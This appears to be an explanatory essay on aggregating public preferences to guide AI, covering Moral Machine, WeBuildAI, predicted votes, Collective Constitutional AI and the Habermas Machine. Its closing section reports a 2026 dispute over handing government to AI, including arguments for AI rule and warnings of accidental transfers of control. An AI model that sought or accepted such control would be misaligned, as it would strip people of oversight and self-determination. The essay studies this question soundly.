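$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

where $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 1 gives 84 per cent. This is another version of the assumption that people are noisily rational.

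A car with a split second to react cannot run 1.3 million models, so the team averaged everyone's weights into a single summary model. When the car faces a new dilemma, it picks the option that model scores highest.

The system doesn't need to run a vote, because the team proved that in the summary model the highest-scoring option wins, or ties for first place, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, including the Borda count. The team also proved that under the Borda and Copeland rules, removing a losing option from the summary model never changes the winner, a guarantee that the reward model in the pool example lacked.

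These guarantees are weaker than they sound, because the summary model describes society as if it were one slightly erratic person. Voting rules agree about it because the averaging has already removed the disagreements between people. Suppose two voters prefer option A to option B by 1 point each, and a third prefers B by 3 points. Their own models predict that the first two would each pick A 84 per cent of the time and that the third almost never would. A therefore gets 56 per cent of the predicted votes and wins. But the average difference in score is

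$$\frac{1 + 1 - 3}{3} = -\frac{1}{3}$$

so the summary model picks B. Averaging the weights amounts to adding utilities, which brings back the comparison between people that voting was supposed to avoid. The common unit here is consistency. Someone whose answers always follow the same pattern gets larger weights than someone who wavers, and so has more influence on the summary.

Such conflicts were rare in the Moral Machine data. Noothigattu and colleagues found that the summary model picked the same winner as a Borda vote among the individual models in 98.2 per cent of test dilemmas with two options, and in 95.1 per cent of those with ten. But both winners came from the fitted models, so these figures don't measure how well the models predict people's votes. The team could not test whether the system picked the option the 1.3 million visitors would have chosen, because nobody knows how they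 would have voted on new dilemmas.

Tests on artificial voters, whose true weights the team knew, give a rough idea of how often the fitted models elect the right winner. With 20 voters, 10 features and five options, they did so 84.3 per cent of the time after 30 choices per voter, and 92.4 per cent after 100. With 20 features, 30 choices gave only 74.6 per cent. Moral Machine had more than 20 features and fewer than 15 choices per person. It also had far more voters, which helps because random errors partly cancel, though errors shared by many of the models would not. In the tests with 10 features and 30 choices, doubling the number of voters to 40 raised accuracy from 84.3 to 89.3 per cent.

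Later work improved the predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so each person's model can draw on other people's answers. For someone who has answered only 14 questions, this also makes her model more like the average person's, which is a drawback if her views are unusual.

### How a minority fares

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how averaging affects a minority. They imagined two groups, with everyone in a group sharing the same preferences, and gave each person's weights the same overall size so consistency no longer mattered. They asked how often the summary model's choice matches the minority's when the groups disagree.

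By their formulas, a minority that makes up 30 per cent of the population wins less than the 30 per cent of disputes one might hope for. It wins about 26 per cent if the groups disagree on half of all pairs of options, and about 13 per cent if they disagree on five pairs out of six. Its share shrinks as it has more at stake, and it never wins if the groups disagree on everything.

Even so, the minority does better than it would if everyone voted on each dilemma separately, because the majority would then win every dispute. The more serious problem is that the minority keeps this advantage only if everyone answers honestly. The majority can exaggerate its differences from the minority until the average matches its own real preferences. Feffer and colleagues proved that if the two groups reach a point where neither can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. In some cases,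 at least one group can always gain by changing its answers again.

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* extended the 2017 system in 2022. It found that the system's choice is still justified if one option counts as better than another whenever a majority prefers it, but it left manipulation for future work. One way to prevent manipulation is to pick a person at random for each decision and follow that person's model. The minority would then win 30 per cent of disputes on average, and nobody would gain by lying. But the city might spend a whole year's budget according to one eccentric resident's wishes.

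### Models that people helped to build

Visitors to Moral Machine answered questions for a study of how people make such decisions, and the idea of using their answers to automate decisions came later. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) involved people from the start. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries.

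The charity's staff matched donors with recipients by hand. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often chose whichever recipient was convenient. As a result, a fifth of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the donations. An algorithm could send more food to poorer areas, but volunteers might have to drive further.

Twenty-three people took part at first, from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each chose between pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in travel time, local poverty, time since the last donation and other features. The team fitted a model to each person's answers, much as Noothigattu and colleagues had. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. They then compared the two models without knowing which was which, looked at the cases where the models gave different results, and picked one to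 vote for them.

Fifteen people completed the process. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own written rule. The team tested both kinds of model for 14 of them, using 50 new comparisons each. On average, the fitted models matched people's answers 83 per cent of the time, and the written rules 78 per cent. But one woman's fitted model matched only 56 per cent of her answers, hardly better than tossing a coin, while her written rule matched 80 per cent. One man chose his written rule even though it matched 76 per cent of his answers and the fitted model matched 90 per cent. He thought that policy should come from principles rather than a series of individual cases, and he trusted his rule more than his own answers. Choosing the more accurate model for him would have given him a representative he didn't want.

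The software combines the models' rankings by Borda count, giving each group a different weight. Participants gave an average of 46 per cent of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Almost everyone, including the donors, gave donors the smallest share or tied them for it. The software shows a dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked recipients and how each group's models ranked them, and the dispatcher makes the decision. Under the same arrangement, the system in the swimmer's city would make recommendations and people would decide.

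When Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of past donations, it distributed food more fairly than the human dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants said they trusted it and considered it fair. But they were a small group of volunteers who had spent hours building it, so their trust doesn't show how the charity's other supporters would react.

WeBuildAI did not model the people who eat the food. The charity did not have their contact details, and the team thought these people knew too little about how deliveries worked, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Participants had a good deal of control over how the models represented them, but the researchers still decided whose views to model.

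*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that a similar vote could govern AI systems built from parts that different people contribute, but it does not implement such a vote. It also mentions giving more influence to people who contribute more, which could favour those with the most data and computing power.

### A simulated citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected people to discuss a public question and look for agreement. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) simulated one. They drew profiles from US census data, with each imaginary citizen's age, job, gender, income and ethnicity, and used a language model to predict what these citizens would prefer. They then retrained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to give each answer about as often as the simulated assembly did.

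The model's choices matched the simulated majority's on 73.2 per cent of test questions before retraining and 90.6 per cent afterwards. Its choices on American policy had been close to those of most other language models, which tend to lean left, and retraining moved its choices away from theirs.

These figures measure agreement with simulated citizens, so they would be just as high if the simulation misrepresented real Americans. A census profile describes a type of person, and two women with the same age, job and income can disagree about a swimming pool. A participant in WeBuildAI could look at her model and reject it, but no real person could do that for a simulated citizen.

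The experiment also assumes that language models have preferences to retrain. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that many people doubt this, and that some researchers treat the models' apparent biases as random by-products of their training data. To test it, they asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving $5,000 or receiving a ceramic mug. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time. A utility function fitted to some of the choices of GPT-4o, one of the larger models, predicted 92 per cent of its other choices. For a model that answered at random, the figure was 50.3 per cent. The larger models were more consistent than the smaller ones.

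This is good evidence that large models answer one kind of question consistently, but weaker evidence that they have stable preferences, because every question forced a choice between two options. Also, if a model always picked the first option, combining its answers from both orders would make it look indifferent, even though its choice depended entirely on the order. In another test, which used open-ended questions, Llama-3.1-8B picked the option that its fitted utility function ranked highest only 36.6 per cent of the time before retraining and 30.0 per cent afterwards. If a city used such a model to stand in for its residents, the result of a vote might depend on how someone phrased the question.

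### Accurate models and wrong results

A model can predict nearly everyone's vote correctly and still get the result wrong. Suppose 55 of 100 residents favour option A and 45 favour option B. If a model gets only seven residents wrong, but all seven are A's supporters, it predicts that B will win 52 to 48. Another model gets a fifth of each side wrong, which is 11 of A's supporters and nine of B's. It still correctly predicts that A will win, by 53 to 47, because most of its errors cancel out.

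| | Votes predicted correctly | Predicted for A | Predicted for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real votes | – | 55 | 45 | A |
| One-sided errors | 93 | 48 | 52 | B |
| Even errors | 80 | 53 | 47 | A |

The 93 per cent accurate model gets the winner wrong because all of its errors favour B, while the 80 per cent accurate model gets it right because most of its errors cancel. Averaging the accuracy for each side would not reveal the problem, since the first model would still score 94 per cent and the second 80.

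One-sided errors are a realistic danger. If A's supporters include most of the people who rarely use the library or answer surveys, the city has less evidence about them, and a model may predict their votes partly from the habits of people who leave more records.

Online consultations already use predicted votes. On platforms such as Polis and Remesh, participants write proposals and vote on other people's, but nobody has time to read them all. In one consultation about the future of Europe, 54,421 people cast 892,273 votes on 4,366 proposals. The average participant voted on about 16, or 0.4 per cent, so a complete table of votes would consist almost entirely of predictions. Platforms use such tables to identify groups of like-minded people and to summarise opinion for officials. Taiwan's government used Polis when working out rules for Uber.

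*Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, September 2026) compared several ways of predicting people's votes across 14 consultations. Some methods use the votes of participants who voted alike, or votes on proposals with similar wording. Others learn hidden patterns in the votes or have a language model predict a person's next vote from their past ones. The team hid some of the votes and checked how well each method predicted them. They also checked whether the predictions preserved the level of support for each proposal, the views of different social groups, and the groups of people who voted alike.

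Accuracy on individual votes was a poor predictor of how well a method did on these other measures. It accounted for only 5 per cent of the variation in how often a method produced a plausible level of support for a proposal, and 13 per cent of the variation in how badly it distorted the views of political groups. Methods with similar accuracy could differ substantially in how much they distorted opinion, and the most accurate method overall ranked fifth and sixth on measures of distortion. In the team's illustrative example, a model predicts 75 per cent of the hidden votes correctly, but support for a popular proposal falls from 80 to 40 per cent.

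Lequeu and colleagues also describe how prediction errors can hide a conflict. Suppose one group supports a new road and opposes a new park, and another group wants the reverse. If a model predicts 50 per cent support for both projects in both groups, it is equally inaccurate for both, so it would pass a standard fairness test. But officials reading the results would not know that the groups disagreed.

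None of the methods did well by the team's standards. Even the best one misjudged support by an average of about 22 percentage points in the group where its error was largest for each proposal. Part of this may be noise, since the team picked out the largest errors and often had few hidden votes from each group. The test for plausible support is also debatable because it compares predictions with the votes cast on a proposal, and the people who saw that proposal may not have been typical. A good model might then be right to predict a different level of support. But having more votes from each participant improved accuracy while doing little to improve results on this test, so more data alone may not solve the problem.

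### What casting a vote adds

If a model could predict the swimmer's vote perfectly, counting the prediction would give the same total as counting her ballot, but she would not have voted.

Lee and colleagues note that Western democracies usually try to earn the consent of the governed by asking for their input, often through elections. Voting probably doesn't amount to consent, since someone who votes to save the pool and loses has hardly agreed to its closure. But she has used a power that the city recognises as hers, and could have used it differently. A prediction of her vote, by contrast, is only information about her, like her height. People can authorise a model to vote for them, as WeBuildAI's participants did, but the model's accuracy doesn't give it that authority.

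People also change their minds when they have to vote. One of the WeBuildAI volunteers had sometimes favoured larger organisations and sometimes smaller ones. When she tried to write a rule, she decided that size should not matter, then checked that decision against new cases. A model fitted to her earlier answers would have kept using a pattern that she rejected once she saw it. An election campaign gives a whole city weeks in which people can reconsider their views like this.

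Designers could also try to predict the campaign's effect, but they would then face the difficulties of extrapolated volition again, for every line of the budget.

A voter can also reject the question by spoiling her ballot, staying at home or, because of the pool, voting against a councillor she otherwise likes. A visitor to Moral Machine who thought that cars should not be programmed to weigh a doctor against an athlete could only pick one of them or leave the website. A model might predict that the swimmer would spoil her ballot, but the prediction would put little pressure on the council, because it would be held in a system the council runs and not counted in public as spoiled ballots can be.

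If residents suspect fraud in an ordinary election, they can demand a recount of the ballots. If a city predicted votes instead, a recount would only confirm that the computer had added up the predictions correctly. To find out whether the predictions were right, the city would have to ask people how they would have voted.

### People who now go unheard

The best reply to these objections is that most public decisions are made without a vote. Nobody voted on which food pantry should get a van full of bread, and a dispatcher with 100 other donations to place often chose whichever was convenient. A city makes thousands of decisions like this every year. Many residents don't vote even in elections, and children and many foreign residents are not allowed to. For these decisions and these people, the realistic alternative to a predicted vote may be an official's guess, which could easily be worse.

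This is a strong argument for using predictions to advise officials about small decisions. It is weaker for large ones, because a city can also ask a random sample of its residents. If 1,000 people in such a sample answer honestly, the result will be within about 3 percentage points of the true figure 19 times out of 20. The model with one-sided errors was wrong by 7 points, and applying it to more residents would not reduce that error. Real samples have one-sided errors too, since some people refuse to answer, but those who do answer can hear arguments first and say the question is bad.

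Predictions may also be least reliable for the people who most need them. Someone who never votes, answers surveys or comes to public meetings leaves little evidence of what she wants, so a model of her will mostly reflect other people's views. Lequeu and colleagues say their work should not make predictions look like a legitimate substitute for participation. They say predictions can only add to consultations that are already broad and representative.

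A city might compromise by counting real votes where it has them and predicting the rest. Suppose 30 of 100 residents vote on the pool, and they choose to keep it by 20 to 10. Of the 70 who don't vote, 32 would keep it and 38 would close it, so a full turnout would save the pool by 52 to 48. If the model wrongly predicts that four of those 32 would close it, the predicted votes become 28 to keep the pool and 42 to close it. The pool then closes by 52 to 48, although most of the people who voted wanted to keep it. The swimmer can make sure the city counts her own vote correctly by casting it, but she can't do this for the four neighbours whose votes the model got wrong, and they may never find out about the error.

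## Public norms in place of a utility function

A city that counts predicted votes doesn't need one utility function for everybody, but its models still score or rank every option for each resident. Some people's values may not fit a ranking, however much data the city collects. Several groups of researchers therefore propose that AI systems follow norms the public has agreed on, since people can accept a rule without ranking every outcome.

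### A hard choice and a small pay rise

Suppose a graduate can become a lawyer or a musician, and after months of thought she ranks neither career above the other. If a single number measured how much she values each career, the two numbers would have to be equal. The law firm then adds £1,000 a year to its offer. She likes the new offer better than the old one, so

$$u(\text{better-paid law}) > u(\text{law}) = u(\text{music})$$

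and she should now prefer law to music. Yet she could easily be as undecided as before, because £1,000 has little to do with why the choice is hard. If so, no assignment of one number to each career fits her judgements. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and it is the usual case against the completeness axiom.

She may not know yet which career she prefers. If so, learning more about both should eventually settle the matter, whereas a real gap in her preferences would remain. Her behaviour won't show whether she is unsure or has no preference to discover, since she has to take one job or the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people. Their own example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

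Another response is to keep utility functions but use several to represent her preferences. Each function is one acceptable way of weighing money against music, and she prefers one option to another only if it has higher utility under every function.

| | Law | Law, £1,000 more | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function that favours security | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Function that favours music | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

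Both functions rank the better-paid law job above the original, but only one ranks law above music, so she has no preference between law and music. If every extra £1,000 adds another 0.01, a rise of more than £10,000 would put law above music on both functions. Storing the functions, and not just the range of scores for each job, matters because the ranges for the two law jobs, 0.40 to 0.60 and 0.41 to 0.61, overlap almost completely. A machine that compared only the ranges couldn't tell that she would rather have the extra money.

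With a set of utility functions, a machine can advise her to accept the pay rise if she becomes a lawyer, but it can't tell her which career to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this limit is appropriate. A machine with a complete ranking might steer her towards the career it scored highest, even though she had not yet formed a preference between the careers.

### Can a rational person leave options unranked?

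The main argument that she should have a complete ranking is another money pump. Suppose she holds the better-paid law offer, and someone proposes swapping it for the music career. She has no preference between them, so she may agree. The same person then proposes swapping music for the original, lower-paid law offer, and she may agree again. If she makes both swaps, she ends up with the same law job at £1,000 a year less.

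Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson used a money pump to defend completeness in 2022 and relied on that argument in defending the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Elliott Thornley replied that someone can escape the pump by refusing any offer she likes less than something she has already turned down. For example, if she has given up a better-paid law job, she will not accept a worse-paid one. Sami Petersen later worked out a rule of this kind and argued that people who follow it can leave options unranked without being vulnerable to money pumps.

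The rule makes her choices depend on her past. Two musicians with the same preferences and the same offer from the law firm might have to answer differently, because only one of them had earlier turned down something better. Gustafsson's argument assumes that a rational person looks only at the options still open to her. But remembering what one has given up seems a small burden if it prevents an exploitative trade, and it is a smaller burden than inventing a preference between two careers. The money pump shows that someone with incomplete preferences has to be careful, which is a much weaker conclusion than that she must have a utility function.

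### Norms for a role

Scores can still work well for narrow tasks. People buying groceries or planning a journey will usually trade quality against cost or comfort against time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a machine with one limited task can maximise a score, but they object to using a score to represent everything a person values.

For machines with wider responsibilities, they propose norms suited to the machine's social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit that it is unsure what a person values. It would help her understand a hard choice but leave the decision to her, let her values change without manipulating them, and refuse to help her hurt other people.

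Companies that train chatbots on ratings already do something similar. They often ask raters which answer is more helpful or less harmful. A rater can judge that without saying which answer she would enjoy, and the two may differ. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted short stories, so adding up their preferences would favour one. A norm could instead give copyright holders a veto, because they could reasonably reject a rule that let everyone copy their work.

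Gabriel similarly argued in 2020 that designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, and stop looking for the true moral theory. In the city, residents who will never agree about the pool might still agree that the budget system must publish its reasons, point out where residents' values conflict, and leave the decision in those cases to the council.

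Gabriel also questioned whether engineers could build a machine first and load any values into it later. A system trained to maximise a total fits utilitarianism well, since utilitarians also want to maximise a total. It fits rights less well, since a right forbids some acts however large the gain. Suppose residents have a right to a public hearing before the city closes anything. If the system represents this right as a 50-point bonus for holding a hearing, it will skip the hearing whenever doing so gains more than 50 points.

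Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people will find it far easier to agree on norms than on a scale for ranking every outcome. This is probably true, but partly because norms leave more undecided. The norms for the budget system don't settle whether the pool should close. People who disagree about values can also disagree about what makes an agreement fair. Some philosophers call an agreement fair if everyone gains from it compared with a fair starting point, but choosing that starting point raises the same difficulty as choosing the zero for the Nash product. Others call it fair only if nobody could reasonably reject it, and then someone has to judge what is reasonable.

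Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when people can't agree, a machine could follow the norms they would accept after negotiating. This saves the time negotiation would take, but someone has to predict an agreement that nobody has made, which is at least as hard as predicting a vote. They also suggest that groups with different values could run separate AI systems when these hardly affect anyone outside the group. Chatbots would meet that condition much more often than systems that manage shared facilities such as swimming pools.

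### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried to train a chatbot on norms written by the public. They used Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* method, in which a language model compares possible answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution, and the chatbot is trained on those comparisons. Anthropic normally writes the constitution, but for this project the researchers asked 1,002 US adults to write one (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

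The participants matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. They used the consultation platform Polis, and each had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers had supplied 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution. They removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They also dropped rules they could not implement through training, such as one requiring the AI to report illegal activity.

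Polis then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

They called the result *group-aware consensus*. It works like the Nash product, with groups in place of individuals. Suppose one principle is supported by 90 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller one, and another is supported by 70 per cent of each. With the reported group sizes of 708 and 386, the first principle has slightly more support overall, at 72 per cent against 70. But multiplying the two groups' support gives it a score of only 0.36, compared with 0.49 for the second.

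The researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution, so they kept the 95 highest-scoring public statements. The lowest qualifying score was about 0.72, which a statement could reach with 85 per cent support in both groups. A statement that everyone in the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one supported would not have qualified, despite having 89 per cent support overall. This protects the smaller group from having principles imposed on it, but it also keeps most disputes out of the resulting constitution.

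Anthropic's post about the same experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports that the public agreed with parts of the company's constitution and had different preferences elsewhere. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively, while the other model was more likely to refuse.

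These results show that a public constitution need not make a chatbot worse. They are weaker evidence that the chatbot does what the public asked, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely it followed the principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated whether models trained this way follow any specific principle. The lower bias might have come from the public's priorities or from a difference in wording that the public never voted on.

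The sample also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because such participants had caused problems in a pilot. Huang and colleagues assumed this would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42 per cent had not, and a chatbot can affect people who have never heard of one.

Many of the principles were also vague. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, list several, including "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". People who disagree about what is right can all vote for the first. The model then has to decide what it means in each conversation, much as a judge has to interpret a law, a comparison Caputo (2026) develops in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*. When statutes and earlier cases support more than one answer, a judge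 has to weigh the considerations and give reasons that later judges can use. A public constitution without a similar body of decided cases leaves the model a good deal of freedom.

### Which value is wiser?

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to get more specific guidance by asking people what they pay attention to when making a choice. They define a value as a criterion that someone uses in choosing and cares about for its own sake. For example, a woman choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend needs it to be open, but only the intimacy it allows counts as a value, because she cares about that for its own sake.

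They tested the method on 500 Americans with three deliberately divisive questions. One was how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what mattered in answering her and summarised the result on a *values card*. Participants who might have disagreed bitterly over "pro-choice" and "pro-life" ended up with cards that were easier to reconcile. One card's criterion was whether the answer encouraged the girl to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and another's was whether it helped her find people with more life experience.

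Participants then saw pairs of cards and said which value was wiser for that situation. Each judgement linked one card to a wiser one, and these links formed a *moral graph*. The highest-ranked values often came from people with relevant experience, such as women who had themselves sought advice about abortion, although these women had no extra votes.

Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if others had not voted their own value the wisest. This is close to what Gabriel hoped for, since people endorsed a result they had not individually chosen. But they had little to lose. The swimmer might also accept, in a discussion of public spending, that a neighbour's value was wiser than hers, and feel differently once the pool closed. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is poorly suited to conflicts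 in which one side can gain only if the other loses.

The chatbot that interviewed people about their values may also have influenced the cards. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Full-Stack Alignment* that after a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to separate what people would have said themselves from what the AI suggested and they accepted. Their warning is about other methods, but it applies to these interviews too. One way to check would be to compare the cards that different chatbots produce from interviews with similar people.

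Using the moral graph could still involve scoring. Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph, but they wanted developers to be able to turn it into an objective function that a model could approximately maximise. Developers would have to choose that function, including a rule for combining the links, even after the public had agreed on the values. If the participants' judgements formed a Condorcet cycle, no score could reproduce them all.

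### Drafting common ground

The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, helps a group write a statement that its members can accept. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free and equal people can reason together. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes the system's two language models. One drafts group statements from the participants' written opinions, and the other, a reward model, predicts how strongly people will endorse each draft. The participants then criticise a statement, and the system revises it.

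Researchers tested the machine on 5,734 people in the UK, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). More than 56 per cent of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and its revised statements included minority criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's view. The researchers reported that groups were less divided after the discussion. A preference of 56 to 44 is modest but impressive for software that can serve many groups at once.

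Scale matters because of what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. As *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains, it is hard to give everyone an equal say, include as many people as possible and have them think carefully, all at the same time. A referendum achieves the first two but doesn't ensure the third, while a well-run citizens' assembly has room for only a few people. Cheap AI mediators could allow many more people to deliberate. But *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and the mediator doesn't reduce that work. *Habermolt* explores sending AI representatives instead, but residents of a city that did this would lose much of what people gain by taking part, including the chance to change their own minds.

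*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people, especially those already sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it. If sceptics stay away, the remaining participants may reach agreement more easily, but their agreement will represent fewer people.

Agreement may also be the wrong target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an argument by the critic Volpe, who says that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus. A machine that searches for the statement with the highest predicted endorsement could find wording that hides a disagreement. If half the swimmer's neighbours want to close the pool and half want to keep it, almost all of them might still endorse "The city should provide good leisure facilities within its means", and the council would be no closer to a decision.

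### From chatbots to institutions

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan, Gabriel and colleagues argue that aligning AI systems with people's values is not enough if the institutions that run them have other goals. For example, someone joins a social network because she wants meaningful connection. The software records this as engagement, the company reports it to advertisers and managers as daily active users, and investors see it as quarterly revenue. Each step loses more information about what she wanted. A better chatbot would not change this if the company still earned more when people scrolled for longer. Edelman and colleagues therefore want to align AI systems and institutions together, which they call *full-stack alignment*.

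Like de Font-Reaulx, they consider utility functions inadequate for this because a ranking doesn't record why someone prefers one thing to another. A woman who puts her career first out of ambition has the same ranking as one who does so under pressure from her family. They are almost as critical of plain written principles. Suppose a chatbot has to "be helpful", and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without the answers, and each of these could count as helpful.

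Their alternative is *thick models of value*, which record how values relate to each other and what justifies them. The moral graph is one example. Such a model might record that a man values his health because he wants to be there for his children. An AI using it could then advise him differently from someone training for a marathon. The model would also filter out slogans, addictions and things people want only as a means to something else, such as wealth.

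This filter can favour some residents, even though Edelman and colleagues say that they constrain only the form that values take and leave the content open. A resident who asks the city for lower taxes might have to explain what she wants the money for before the system counted her request as a value, while her neighbour's wish for a beautiful park would count immediately. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations, so nobody knows how it would perform in a city or a company.

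Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that public input usually comes late, when a company fine-tunes a model it has already built. They would let affected people influence earlier decisions too, from whether to build the system at all to the choice of data, labels, design and training goals. People could later help decide whether the finished system is good enough to release and what information it may use after release.

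The voting rule should suit the decision. To set a numerical limit, such as how much bias a hiring system may show, Bachmann and colleagues suggest a rule based on the median, the middle answer when all answers are ranked. This makes exaggeration much less useful. In the earlier example, three residents wanted the pool to open for 40, 10 and 10 hours a week. When the system used the average, the swimmer could get her 40 hours by pretending to want 100. The median is 10 whatever she claims. But the rule encourages honesty by ignoring how strongly people feel, so the median is still 10 if she needs the pool every day for her health and the others hardly care.

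Bachmann and colleagues also propose testing finished systems against standards from social choice theory. One, *participation*, requires that nobody get a worse result by stating her preferences than by staying silent. No one can prove that a complicated AI system meets this standard, so testers could run the system many times with and without each person's input and count the failures. Another is that a group making up a given share of the people affected should influence at least that share of the decisions over time. The averaged models of self-driving car dilemmas failed a similar test, because a 30 per cent minority won less than 30 per cent of the disputes.

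A system that ignores all public input can still pass some of these tests, because it treats everyone equally and stating a preference never makes the result worse. Bachmann and colleagues say that many current systems have no way of taking such input, which they call "an even more extreme form of dictatorship" than following one voter.

### Who can change the rules

Bachmann and colleagues treat the company that builds an AI system as an outsider in their model, leaving it off the list of people with preferences because it ultimately decides what the system does. For comparison, they cite other researchers' *Democracy Levels Framework*, which ranges from minimal consultation to substantial collective control, and a company can stop at consultation if it likes. In the public constitution experiment, the public supplied the principles, but researchers from the company and its partner chose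 the participants, the moderation rules, the formula and the cut-off. Huang and colleagues describe these choices as subjective. They published them along with the votes, so outsiders can check how much a different choice would have changed the result, though they have no say in the choices themselves.

Each trial also drew its participants from a single country. A thousand Americans can't represent a chatbot's users in Nigeria or Japan, and for this reason Huang and colleagues say designers should define the relevant public explicitly. With a worldwide sample, designers would also have to decide how to weight the responses. Counting every person equally would give India about four times as much influence as the United States, while counting every country equally would give each Icelander thousands of times as much influence as each Indian.

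Bachmann and colleagues accept that some groups may deserve more weight because a system affects them more. They want people to settle the weights democratically, perhaps through a council advised by experts. But somebody has to choose the council's members and voting rule, and if a second council did that, it would need its own rules. In practice, the chain ends at a body whose rules people already use. The city has its elected council, but the users of a global chatbot have no such body. A better sampling method cannot settle whether public input could give a company or a machine the right to decide for them.

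## The 2026 dispute over handing government to AI

In the autumn of 2026, people who build AI began to argue in public about *handover*, which means deliberately placing AI systems in governing positions in the belief that they will serve human interests. Someone can support handover and still reject the more extreme view that AI should replace humanity.

In June, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) had made a detailed philosophical case for handing government to AI in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. The blogger argued that future AI systems could be more virtuous than people, because developers can try to make them moral, while evolution had no such aim in shaping people. The systems could also be much more intelligent, and fast enough to deal with dangers that develop too quickly for human governments. The blogger would give power only to systems with stable preferences, a talent for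 philosophy and prior success in smaller jobs, such as running a company, and only if people had good evidence that the systems were not scheming.

### The quarrel in November

On 25 November the news site Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that a similar view was common inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's summary of the report, some employees associated with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to agree that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed this.

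Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit reproduced. He called giving governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, and that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for such decisions. He said this argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. He distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and had mixed views on automating those tasks. In politics, he wants AI to help citizens find common ground and leave the decisions to them.

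Other executives had already spoken against handover. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that society should not be "okay" with a handover. Amodei answered that some of his rivals repeat slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic.

OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, called handover a "silent consensus" in AI safety circles, but added that not everyone who expects it thinks it would be good. Handover could happen without anyone choosing it. If a company that lets its AI make every decision outperforms companies that wait for human approval, its competitors will feel pressure to stop waiting. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman said companies would have to guard against accidental transfers of control as well as intentional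 ones.

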